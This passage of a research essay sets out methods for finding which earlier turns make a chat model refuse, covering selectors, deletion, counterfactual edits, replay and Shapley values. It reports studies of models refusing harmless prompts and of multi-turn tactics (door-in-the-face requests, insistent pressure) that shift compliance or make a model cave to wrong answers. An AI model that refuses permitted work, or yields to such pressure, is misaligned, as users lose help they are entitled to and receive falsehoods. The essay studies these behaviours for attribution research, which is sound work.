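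Earlier researchers also wanted to reduce computation. Chen and colleagues' method explains an example in one pass, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of runs of the original model. For language models, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes training one function across many examples to predict the effects of ablations, instead of fitting new scores to each example. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead reduces the computation needed to estimate the effects of single deletions in each context, which may suit an auditor with only a few cases.

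Suitable training conversations may be hard to find. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tried to train a model to explain when a role-play system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, would turn a reply into a refusal. Such changes were so rare in the training data that the model never learned to predict them. A turn selector could fail in the same way. If nearly all the refusals in its training set depend on the final request alone, v(none) is close to v(N), so the scorer can do well by keeping no earlier turns and may learn to keep none in every conversation. The tester should therefore look for conversations in which v(N) is high and v(none) is low, and perhaps add counterfactual edits that remove the refusal.

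### From beer reviews to existing models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced learned selection for text. Their generator picks words from a review, and their encoder predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. Both learn together, by policy gradient, to minimise

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches between selected and unselected words

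The λ₂ term favours whole phrases over scattered words. The training data doesn't label which words to select, so the generator has to learn this from the ratings.

In beer reviews, 96.3% of the words that the best generator selected for appearance were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that ranked words by attention. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. These results show that the selections look sensible to people. A reader might also draw the stronger conclusion that the selected words must be the reason for the prediction, because the encoder receives only those words.

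Lei and colleagues built a new predictor that works from selected words, but an auditor usually needs to explain an existing model. Chen and colleagues designed their method for that, and its training target is the existing model's output, correct or not. A refusal selector would likewise learn from what the chat model did, including its needless refusals.

Formally, Chen and colleagues maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output. Computing this exactly is impractical, so they train a second network g alongside the selector and maximise the average of

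log g(y | x_S)

where x_S is the input with the unselected features set to zero and y is the output that the original model gave for the full input. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, g is in effect a surrogate trained to match the original model. The original model never receives the masked input, so the selected features are the ones that suffice for g.

For refusals, a surrogate would replace millions of calls to a large chat model with calls to a small classifier, but training it together with the selector can make the explanations worthless.

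### Selectors that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained Chen and colleagues' method to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor named the digit correctly from that pixel 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can convey the digit, although its value contains too little information to do so. The selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise a 7 and pick a pixel in a position that the predictor learns to associate with 7.

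Jethani and colleagues prove that the training rewards a selector for encoding the label in its choice of features. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the training penalizes each extra feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per example. Refusals have only two labels, so the code could be simple. The selector could keep turn 1 when the model refused, even if that turn is just a greeting, and keep nothing when the model answered. The predictor would then learn that any selected turn means a refusal.

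To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with about half the pixels hidden at random. Because EVAL-X is never trained on the selector's choices, it can't learn the code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Explain | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

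INVASE and BASE-X also train the selector and predictor together, but REAL-X, the remedy Jethani and colleagues propose, does not. The 11.4% for Learning to Explain is barely better than guessing among ten digits. Retraining an evaluator on the selected pixels would not have exposed the problem, because the new evaluator could learn the code too. An auditor would face the same problem after training a refusal classifier on the turns a selector picked and treating the classifier's accuracy as confirmation.

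Joint training can also hide a feature that decides which other features matter. Suppose turn 1 gives the user's age, and the model's decision depends on turn 2 for children and on turn 3 for adults. The selector can read the age and keep only turn 2 or turn 3. The predictor learns to apply the rule for children whenever it receives turn 2, so the explanations never include the age even though every decision depends on it. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, the jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of examples, and REAL-X selected it for all of them.

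### Preventing and detecting the problem

The training loop described earlier rules out a learned code because the chat model is frozen and never adapts to the selector. Jethani and colleagues object that masked inputs may look nothing like the data a frozen model was trained on. This probably matters less for chats than for images, because removing turns from a conversation often just leaves a shorter conversation. But the selector may still find a subset of turns that triggers a refusal for a reason that didn't apply in the full conversation.

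If a surrogate is needed to reduce calls to the model, it should be trained on random masks. REAL-X trains its predictor on inputs in which each feature is kept with probability one half, and trains its selector against that predictor without letting the selector affect the predictor's training. REAL-X did well under EVAL-X partly because both are trained in the same way. Rankings by two radiologists are stronger evidence. They ranked explanations of 50 chest X-rays without knowing which method had produced each one, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method. However, training on random masks can make the selector choose more irrelevant features. On one artificial dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

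For refusals, the tester also has to decide what the surrogate should predict. REAL-X's predictor estimates the label of the full input from part of it. If users who state harmful wishes also tend to open with the same greeting, the greeting helps predict that the full conversation ended in a refusal, even if it never causes the chat model to refuse. To approximate v(S), the tester should instead train the surrogate on the chat model's replies to the randomly masked conversations.

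A comprehensiveness term makes it harder for a selector to get away with picking turns that don't matter. One version of the loss, which covers both of ERASER's scores, is

(v(N) − v(S))² + λ|S| + μ v(N without S)

where μ sets how much the remaining refusals count. In the dog example with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, {1} costs 0.1004 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.286 and {1,3} costs 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.204, so the selector would now keep both statements of the wish. The term requires a second set of replies for every mask. It also rewards removing a turn that the final request needs in order to make sense, if the model then asks what the user means.

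A tester should also compare the selector with random sets of turns of the same size. *Lost with a Map* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a controller that corrects the constraints in a model's draft searches during a dialogue. The learned selector did better than random targeting at the same rate and better than its own scores after shuffling, on models from both the Qwen and Llama families. Shuffling would be useful for refusals too, because if a mask from one conversation works just as well on another, the selector has probably learned which positions to keep regardless of what the turns contain.

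### Evidence from unsafe conversations

The closest study to a refusal selector is *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026). It examines the opposite failure, in which an assistant helps with a harmful goal, and looks for the user messages that led to it. Its model, MTAG-Probe, classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe and scores the user's turns and words as evidence for that verdict rather than for a refusal.

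The labels came from experiments that replaced a user turn in an unsafe conversation with a neutral message, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far, kept the other user turns, and had the assistant reply again. A turn counted as strong evidence if the unsafe score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it fell by 0.25 to 0.40. The experiments also tested shorter spans within turns. The probe then learned to predict these labels through ordinary supervised training. All the replacements happen before training, which avoids the problem of passing gradients through a mask.

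To test the probe, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the 15% of user words that it ranked highest and had it classify the conversation again. For comparison, they deleted the same number of words in other ways. In one, they deleted random spans from the turns the probe had chosen, to test whether the exact words mattered. Another, a baseline called LOTO, masked one user turn at a time and ranked the turns by how far the probe's unsafe score fell. The table gives the share of 182 held-out unsafe conversations whose verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

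| Words deleted | From any user turn | From earlier turns only |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by MTAG-Probe | 48.4% | 35.7% |
| Random spans in the probe's chosen turns | 44.0% | 35.7% |
| Ranked highest by LOTO | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Matched random words | 11.2% | 11.0% |

The probe initially detected only 78.6% of these conversations as unsafe, so 48.4% is about 62% of the verdicts that could change. Choosing the right turns accounts for most of the effect, since random spans within them did nearly as well as the highest-ranked words. The last column is more relevant here because it leaves the final request unchanged, and in that column the trained probe beat LOTO by only 2.7 points. LOTO needs an extra run of the classifier for every turn, but this classifier is small, so the probe's advantage on earlier turns is modest.

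The same probe chose the words and produced the verdict, so the table mostly shows that its two outputs agree. Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the words and had the original chat models write new replies. Among the 99 conversations whose final reply was still unsafe when rerun without deletions, the probe's deletions made the reply safe 84.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for random deletions. This is better evidence that the chosen words affected the chat models. But a safe reply could be a refusal or a harmless answer, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would find the cause of a refusal.

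Classification accuracy was a poor guide to explanation quality. A version of the probe that scored each turn without information from the others detected unsafe conversations better than the full probe, with an average precision of 97.5% compared with 94.5%, but deleting the words it chose changed only 17.0% of verdicts. A selector that predicts refusals well may likewise be poor at finding the turns those refusals depend on. The full probe also marked evidence in 26.6% of conversations where the labels contained none.

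Adapting the design to refusals would require making assistant replies eligible for selection. MTAG-Probe excludes them, but a model's own earlier refusal may be what keeps it refusing. The labels would also need to change. In the dog example, removing turn 1 or turn 3 alone lowers the refusal rate by at most 0.04. If replacing either turn with a neutral one had a similar effect, both would fall far short of the 0.25 threshold, and the selector would train on a conversation in which no turn counted as evidence.

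## The view that dependence is shown by removing or changing turns

When people say that a model refused because of turn 4, they usually mean that it would have been less likely to refuse without turn 4. The counterfactual view defines dependence as this difference, so a refusal depends on a turn if removing the turn, or changing its content, lowers the refusal rate. Showing the model turn 4 alone doesn't test this, because it removes the other turns and keeps turn 4.

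A tester can remove or change a turn and rerun the conversation as often as the budget allows. The model and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so any difference in the refusal rate beyond sampling error comes from the tester's change. The result also answers questions people tend to have about refusals, such as a user who wants to know whether they would have got an answer if they hadn't mentioned something, or an engineer who wants to know whether the model will still refuse once a summary leaves a turn out.

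Removing one turn also leaves the rest of the conversation in place, which matters when turns affect one another. In the invented conversation with the novel and the exam, removing any one of the three turns lowers the refusal rate from 0.92 to 0.20 or less, which shows that the refusal depends on all three. When turn 1 was shown alone, it looked like a complete explanation.

### Removing turns singly and in groups

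Leave-one-turn-out measures, for each turn i,

v(N) − v(N without i)

which is the comprehensiveness of a set containing only that turn. A conversation of 20 turns needs 21 refusal rates, or 2,100 calls at 100 replies each, about a tenth of what backward elimination can take. *LOTAPO* (2026) uses the same comparison to train models that search for information over several turns. Average exact-match accuracy rose from 0.273 to 0.285 when leave-one-turn-out replaced a method that assigns credit forwards through the conversation. That is a small gain, and on a task unrelated to refusals.

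In the dog example, the user states the wish to make the dog ill in turn 1 and repeats it in turn 3.

| Turns removed | Turns left | Refusal rate | Drop from 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

A tester who stopped after the first three rows would conclude that no earlier turn matters much. This is the standard problem for the counterfactual view, but its defenders have a reasonable reply. The user expressed the wish twice, so testing what would have happened if they had never expressed it requires removing both turns. That test gives the right answer, provided the tester thinks to try that pair.

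The small drops would also be hard to detect. With 50 replies per condition and a true refusal rate of 0.95, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 50), or about 0.03. If the true rates in two conditions are 0.97 and 0.93, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, as large as the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 460 replies per condition. Testing many turns also increases the risk of false alarms. If 20 turns have no effect and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be around 64% for independent tests, but is somewhat different in practice because every test shares the same estimate of v(N). The simplest correction for 20 tests raises the requirement to about 880 replies per condition.

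Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user argue for a fixed wrong answer to a factual question, with growing insistence, and then ask the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman measured how much more likely the model still was to give the wrong answer than in a conversation without pressure. For five combinations of model and dataset with large effects, Shnaidman tested removing more and more of the pressure.

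| Turns removed | Average extra probability on the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.462 |
| The most insistent turn | 0.408 |
| The medium and most insistent turns | 0.278 |
| All turns with pressure | 0.001 |

If we removed only the most insistent turn, we would attribute 12% of the effect to it, although the turns together account for nearly all of it. Five combinations is a small sample, and the outcome is an answer probability rather than a refusal. The removed turns also contain the model's own answers under pressure, so those answers may cause part of the effect. Still, I expect refusals to behave similarly when a user keeps returning to the same point.

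Choosing which turns to remove together is difficult in practice, because twenty turns contain 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A tester can group the turns that state the same fact or wish, but this relies on reading the transcript correctly, and the tester may overlook the assistant's own replies. Showing the model each turn alone first can suggest which ones to remove together.

The largest group of turns that can be removed is the entire history, which users sometimes do themselves by pasting a refused request into a new chat. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) traced such resends among people asking for stories in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Among users who tried both, resending the same text avoided another refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the old one. This gap is consistent with the earlier context, including the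 refusal itself, making another refusal more likely. But users chose which requests to resend and where, so the requests resent in new conversations may differ from those resent in old ones. The comparison also can't show which part of the old conversation mattered.

### Changing one fact

Removing a turn takes out everything in it. If a long message about a road trip happens to include the height of the user's van, deleting the message also removes the destination, the tone and perhaps the reason for the final request. A counterfactual edit changes the height and leaves the rest. Its effect is

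v(N) − v(N with i replaced by i′)

where i′ is the edited version of turn i.

*DailySafe* includes an experiment with 60 conversations, each in two versions, in which one earlier user message either leaves a risk in place or removes it. In one pair, for example, the garage clearance is 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is 2.26 metres tall in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies stay the same. Four models answered each version three times, for 180 trials per model and version. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled each final reply as intervening, proceeding, asking for clarification or unclear. A reply that supported the user's plan counted as proceeding even if it added routine precautions.

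| Model | Proceeded, risk present | Proceeded, risk cleared | Interventions that switched to proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 119 of 144 (82.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 126 of 174 (72.4%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 117 of 168 (69.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 130 of 157 (82.8%) |

Clearing the risk raised the proceed rate by 64.4 to 72.2 percentage points. The last column gives the share of trials with an intervention when the risk was present that changed to proceeding in the matched version. Random variation probably explains little of this change, because the models rarely proceeded with the risk present, so rerunning that version would seldom have produced the same switch.

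The interventions that didn't switch are harder to interpret. The model may have reacted to something else in the conversation, missed the edited fact, or asked a question instead. The labels may also contain errors. Human reviewers agreed with 89.7% of the same judge's safety scores on 300 conversations, but they checked the benchmark's main scores, not these four labels. The judge was also one of the four models tested.

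Intervention is also a broader category than refusal. Telling the driver to park somewhere else would presumably count, although it refuses nothing and may be exactly what the driver needed. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that an earlier fact can control a model's safety behaviour when everything else stays the same, but it doesn't measure how often such a fact controls a refusal.

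The edit also replaces a dangerous fact with a safe one, which is different from just removing it. A driver who says that the van is 2.00 metres tall gives the model a reason to approve. If the driver never mentioned the height, the model might ask for it. In the dog example, changing "I want to make the dog ill" to "I want to keep the dog safe" would remove a reason to refuse and add a reason to answer. Comparing the edited version with one without the turn would separate these two effects.

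### What to compare a turn with

The choice of comparison can reverse the direction of an effect. The clearest evidence comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which tested the same final requests after four different openings. The paper borrows from a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less.

Each of the 60 final requests asked for one unflattering opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. Comparing compliance after an easy question on the same topic with compliance given no history measures the effect of an ordinary earlier exchange. For the unrelated refusal,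 the user first makes the larger version of a request on a different topic, and comparing this with no history measures the effect of having just refused something. Comparing the larger version of the same request with the unrelated refusal isolates the effect of the user retreating from the larger request.

The last comparison works well because each larger request opened the same number of conversations in both conditions. The models' refusal rates for these openings differed by at most 1.7 points between conditions. The table shows the change in compliance relative to no history, in percentage points, for six of the nine models.

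| Model | After easy question | After unrelated refusal | After larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |

(The unrelated refusals come from a repeat of the experiment with its own baseline, which differed from the original by about two points at most.)

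Adding the same earlier exchange, in which a larger request was refused, raised the share of requests Opus 5 answered from 29.3% to 65.8% and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%. The content of the earlier turn also mattered, not only the fact of a refusal. On all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 percentage points higher after the larger version of the same request than after an unrelated one, and the difference was statistically significant on seven.

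The baseline needs to be stated because it can change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 43.3% of the time after the larger request, which is 15.5 points lower than with no history but 2.3 points higher than after the easy question. Using the easy question as the baseline instead of no history would have changed the qualitative conclusion for five of the nine models. Both baselines are legitimate, since deleting the only earlier turn compares it with no history, while replacing it with a harmless one compares it with an ordinary exchange. The study didn't test a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so it can't fully separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject.

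The study counted a reply as compliance only when two judges agreed that it complied. Partial answers, clarifying questions and split verdicts counted as non-compliance, so a fall in compliance isn't always an equal rise in refusals. The study also included each model's own reply to the opening message, and those replies varied. Both judges labelled Opus 5's reply to the larger request a full refusal only 57.5% of the time. After a full refusal, it answered the smaller request in 42.3% of conversations, compared with at least 97% otherwise. Some of the apparent effect of being refused may therefore come from the model having already started to answer. The requests that drew full refusals may also have been the harder ones.

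The result also did not carry over to ordinary refusals. On requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, none of the six models tested gained significantly from the larger request, and Opus 5's estimate was a 13.3-point loss with a wide interval. Rewriting the final request, rather than changing an earlier turn, had a far more reliable effect. When the researchers turned 265 requests for usable content into requests for explanations of the same topics, the models answered 263 of them every time. This is a reason to check first how much of a refusal the conversation history could explain.

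Sampling more replies reduces the error for a single disputed refusal, but for a claim about a type of conversation, testing more conversations usually helps more. In the experiment on Opus 5 with 60 requests, going from one reply to ten per condition narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten replies per condition, going from 10 requests to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points.

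### Refusals that the chat model didn't write

Some refusals come from a separate classifier the provider runs on incoming requests. In the door-in-the-face study's screening of 7,664 benchmark prompts, Anthropic's input classifier blocked 794 prompts to Opus 5, and Opus 5 itself refused 790. The classifier therefore caused about half of what a user would see as the model refusing. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier's share of refusals varies widely between products. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 policy blocks on the same 7,664 prompts, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks.

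The study identified blocks from the provider's error codes and stop reasons, and analysed only the refusals that models wrote, on the ground that no conversational turn can affect a block. That is right for a classifier that reads only the latest message. If a classifier read the whole conversation, removing a turn might well lift the block, but this would show what the classifier depends on rather than the chat model. Either way, combining blocks and written refusals in one rate makes it impossible to tell how a turn affects the chat model. An auditor who has only the transcript, without the provider's codes, may be unable to separate them.

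### Whether an altered conversation is a fair test

The main objection to all these tests is that the model may react to the alteration itself. A conversation with missing turns is an unusual input, and the refusal rate could change either because the content is gone or because the remaining text no longer makes sense.

Older explanation methods have the same problem. Hase and colleagues (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, noted that evaluations on text typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values. The altered text can be out of distribution, meaning unlike what the model saw in training. Hase and colleagues argue for keeping altered inputs within the distribution, partly because of what readers take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that a turn caused a refusal will assume that the model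 responded to the turn's content, and a model's reaction to garbled text doesn't support that assumption.

Deleting a whole turn often leaves an ordinary shorter chat, but the chat stops making sense if later messages refer back to the missing turn. For example, a user who writes "as I said, it keeps barking" now seems to be inventing an earlier remark. Deletion also shortens the history, which may itself change the result. A single easy question has large effects on compliance, which suggests that the presence of any earlier turn can affect refusals.

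Replacing a turn with neutral text keeps the number of turns the same. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". To test whether shorter text explained the result, it also tried repeating the word to match the length of the original reply. In 264 conversations, average task scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 with the repeated word. Shortening therefore seems to explain little of the change in those tasks. But a reply that repeats one word eighty times is unnatural, and none of the tasks measured refusals. Subramanian and colleagues similarly used neutral user messages to label the training data for MTAG-Probe.

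The result of such a test also depends on what replaces the removed text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reducing the history in real conversations. Replacing each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers at least as good as those with the full history. Replacing each reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]" lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. The study judged answer quality, but the same distinction applies to refusals. If the model still refuses when a summary replaces a reply, the tester learns that the exact wording was not needed for the refusal, but not whether the gist was, because the summary keeps it.

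| Change to turns 1 and 3 in the dog example | What the result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete both turns | Effect of the turns compared with their absence | Shorter history, and possibly broken references |
| Replace both with small talk about dogs | Effect compared with an ordinary exchange | The small talk can have effects of its own |
| Change the wish to harm into a wish to protect | Effect of the harmful purpose compared with a benign one | The benign purpose is itself a reason to answer |
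| Keep both and add a message withdrawing the wish | Whether the model accepts the withdrawal | The original turns are still there to affect the reply |

Retraction, in the last row, is the weakest substitute for removal. In Shnaidman's experiments, having the user retract the false claim restored the model's normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while removing the history restored it in all 14. If a tester adds "ignore what I said earlier" and still gets refusals, those refusals may still depend on the earlier turns. A tester with access to the model's internals can also leave the text in place and block the model's attention to it.

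The objection matters more when the effect is small. *DailySafe* gives a rough idea of how much a change of format alone can do. Merging all the user's messages and images into a single request, with the facts and their order intact, changed the benchmark's safety rates by between −10.8 and +6.5 points across 16 models. Part of that comes from losing the earlier replies, in which a model could have warned the user sooner. The safety rate also differs from the proceed rate, but shifts of this size are unlikely to explain changes of 64 points or more when a single fact changed. A drop of 0.04 in a refusal rate could easily be an artefact of the alteration.

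It helps to alter the turn in more than one way. If deleting it, replacing it with small talk and changing its stated purpose all lower the dog example's refusal rate from 0.97 to nearly zero, the drop is unlikely to be an artifact of any one alteration. If only deletion lowers the rate, the tester should check whether later turns now refer to missing text. An easy control is to reword the harmless turn 2 in the same style without changing its meaning, which shows how much the rate changes from editing alone.

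### Recorded and regenerated replies

Removing a turn doesn't necessarily remove its content. If the assistant's reply in turn 2 had included "I still can't help you make the dog ill", deleting turns 1 and 3 would have left the wish in the conversation, in the assistant's words, and the refusal rate might have stayed high.

Later replies often repeat earlier material. Huang and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user asked for clustering code and later told the assistant to use a different method. The model carried over a distance setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that earlier reply was absent. *Tokengeist* (2026) deals with longer chains, in which an assistant's reply condenses earlier context and a later answer draws on that reply. Methods that searched the whole transcript in one pass recovered 11% to 38% of the original sources,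 compared with 82% to 94% for a search that followed the chain back turn by turn. These results concern ordinary answers and agents' work, but a refusal could depend on earlier context through the model's own replies in the same way.

After removing turn 1, the tester can either keep the assistant's recorded replies or replay the user's later messages and have the model write new replies. Keeping the recorded replies shows what turn 1 contributed directly, given everything the assistant went on to write. This is the appropriate way to test whether the model was reacting to the text of turn 1 when it refused. Having the model write new replies also removes turn 1's effects on those replies, which is necessary for testing whether the conversation would have ended in a refusal if the user had never written turn 1.

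*DailySafe* kept the assistant's replies fixed, and in 30 of the 60 pairs they were neutral acknowledgements. Clearing the risk in those pairs raised the proceed rate by 56.7 to 65.6 points, so the effect is large even when the replies don't repeat the edited fact. The effect is somewhat smaller than in the full set, but the other 30 pairs were different conversations, so the difference may have nothing to do with the replies.

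Whether the history contains recorded replies or the tested model's own can change the conclusion. Huang and colleagues mainly used the replies recorded in their datasets, and replacing these with placeholders lowered answer quality a little. When they instead fed each model's own replies back into the conversation, the version with placeholders often did about as well as the full history. For refusals, an auditor should be especially wary of testing one model on a history that another model wrote, because the tested model may respond differently to a refusal it would never have made itself.

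*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* used a replay procedure called Turn Surgery to find which assistant replies affected the outcome. The procedure keeps everything before the chosen reply, replaces that reply with "Acknowledged", and then resends the recorded later user messages, with the model writing a new reply to each. The study applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. At least one replacement improved the outcome in 63.7% of them, and two-thirds of those had several replies whose replacement helped. Replacing an early refusal in the same way would show whether it kept later refusals going.

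These figures need some caution. Among 60 replacements chosen for their large effects, only 43 (71.7%) produced the same kind of outcome (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs, even at temperature 0. Because the 237 conversations had all gone badly the first time, some would have gone better on a second attempt without any replacement. Rerunning the unedited conversations as often as the edited ones would show how many. A test of refusals that includes only conversations ending in a refusal has the same problem and needs the same control. Regenerating replies also adds variation at every turn, so the tester has to sample several complete continuations instead of many replies to a single history.

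Replay also keeps the user's later messages as they were, so the study claims only to describe what happens given those messages. It does not account for how a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next. A person who gets "Acknowledged" instead of a refusal might drop the subject or press it harder. In the dog example, the user may have repeated the wish in turn 3 only because the assistant refused to help in turn 1. The user might not have written turn 3 after a different reply, so a replay that includes it may test a conversation that would not have happened.

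## Dividing credit among turns across many subsets

Adding turn 1 of the dog conversation to an empty history raises the refusal rate by 0.93, but removing it from the full history lowers the rate by only 0.04. The two tests differ only in whether the other turns, particularly turn 3, are present. The sufficiency view relies on the first kind of test and the counterfactual view on the second. Defenders of a third view see no reason to prefer either, and they define a turn's contribution as the average amount it adds to the refusal rate across many combinations of the other turns.

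A tester who removes turns one at a time has to guess which ones repeat each other, but a large enough sample of subsets will include some with one copy and not the other. Averaging over subsets also helps when the tester doesn't have a particular edit in mind. For example, an engineer whose software compacts long sessions may not know which turns the next summary will leave out, so a turn's average effect across many partial histories is more useful to them than its effect in one.

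### The Shapley value

The best-known average of this kind is the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. For a conversation, the tester starts with no earlier turns, adds them one at a time, and records how much the refusal rate rises as each one joins. A turn's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders of adding. (The prompt itself always shows the turns in their original sequence.) As a formula,

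φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of turns and the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain turn i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the turns in S come before turn i. The dog example has six orders.

| Order of adding | Turn 1 adds | Turn 2 adds | Turn 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.02 |
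| 2, 1, 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0 | 0.465 |

Leave-one-turn-out gave 0.04 for turn 1 and 0.02 for turn 3. The Shapley values add up to 0.95, which is exactly v(N) − v(none).

*SAVOIR* (2026), which uses Shapley values to credit single utterances for the outcome of a dialogue, calls this property efficiency and lists three others. Turns that contribute identically get the same value (symmetry), and a turn that never changes anything gets zero (null player). A turn's value for the sum of two quantities is the sum of its values for each (additivity). Additivity is useful for refusals because a tester who counts safety refusals separately from refusals for lack of information can compute values for each kind and add them to get the values for both kinds together.

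### Turns that are harmless apart

In another invented conversation, the user says in turn 1 that the neighbour's dog barks all night and they can't take much more of it. In turn 2, they add that the dog gets in through a gap in the fence and eats whatever it finds in their garden. The final request is again which foods are toxic to dogs. This isn't very alarming after turn 1 alone, and after turn 2 alone it sounds like concern for the dog. After both, it sounds like the user may be planning to poison the dog. The refusal rates are v(none) = 0.02, v(1) = 0.05, v(2) = 0.04 and v(1,2) = 0.90.

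Leave-one-turn-out gives 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 for turn 1 and 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for turn 2. These add up to 1.71, although the whole history raised the refusal rate by only 0.88. The method counts the joint effect twice because removing either turn eliminates it. Shapley values instead divide the joint effect between the turns, giving (0.03 + 0.86)/2 = 0.445 for turn 1 and (0.02 + 0.85)/2 = 0.435 for turn 2.

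| Conversation and turn | Rise when shown alone | Leave-one-turn-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wish, turn 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.485 |
| Repeated wish, turn 3 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.465 |
| Gap in the fence, turn 1 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.445 |
| Gap in the fence, turn 2 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.435 |

The Shapley values are nearly the same in the two conversations, even though either turn is enough in the first and the second needs both. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which kind of conversation they have, while the other two columns make it obvious. A tester who reports Shapley values should therefore also report how pairs of turns interact:

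v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(none)

This is 0.97 − 0.95 − 0.93 + 0.02 = −0.89 for the repeated wish and 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.83 for the gap in the fence. A negative number means the turns' effects overlap, and a positive number means the turns have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested how well Shapley-based methods find such interactions. The models were classifiers that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options, and Delaunay planted rules in them so that the true interactions were known. When any one of several triggers could set off a rule, the methods recovered 57.1% to 82.1% of the pairwise interactions using probabilities and 89.3% to 100% using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability already close to 1 has little room to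 rise when a second trigger appears, but the log-odds can keep rising. When a rule required all the triggers, the choice of scale made little difference.

Delaunay's classifiers took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds to process 512 subsets of an input, and a set of nine turns has 512 subsets. These classifiers don't write refusals, but if a provider's input classifier worked the same way, averaging over subsets would be fast for the requests it blocks.

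### Estimating scores from random subsets

A chat model takes much longer, and exact Shapley values for 20 turns would need over a million refusal rates. Testers therefore work from a sample of subsets. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, did this to find which parts of a document had led a model to make a particular statement. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
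2. Make a number of ablated contexts, keeping each source with probability one half.
3. For each ablated context, compute the probability that the model would give its original response, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present.

The linear model is

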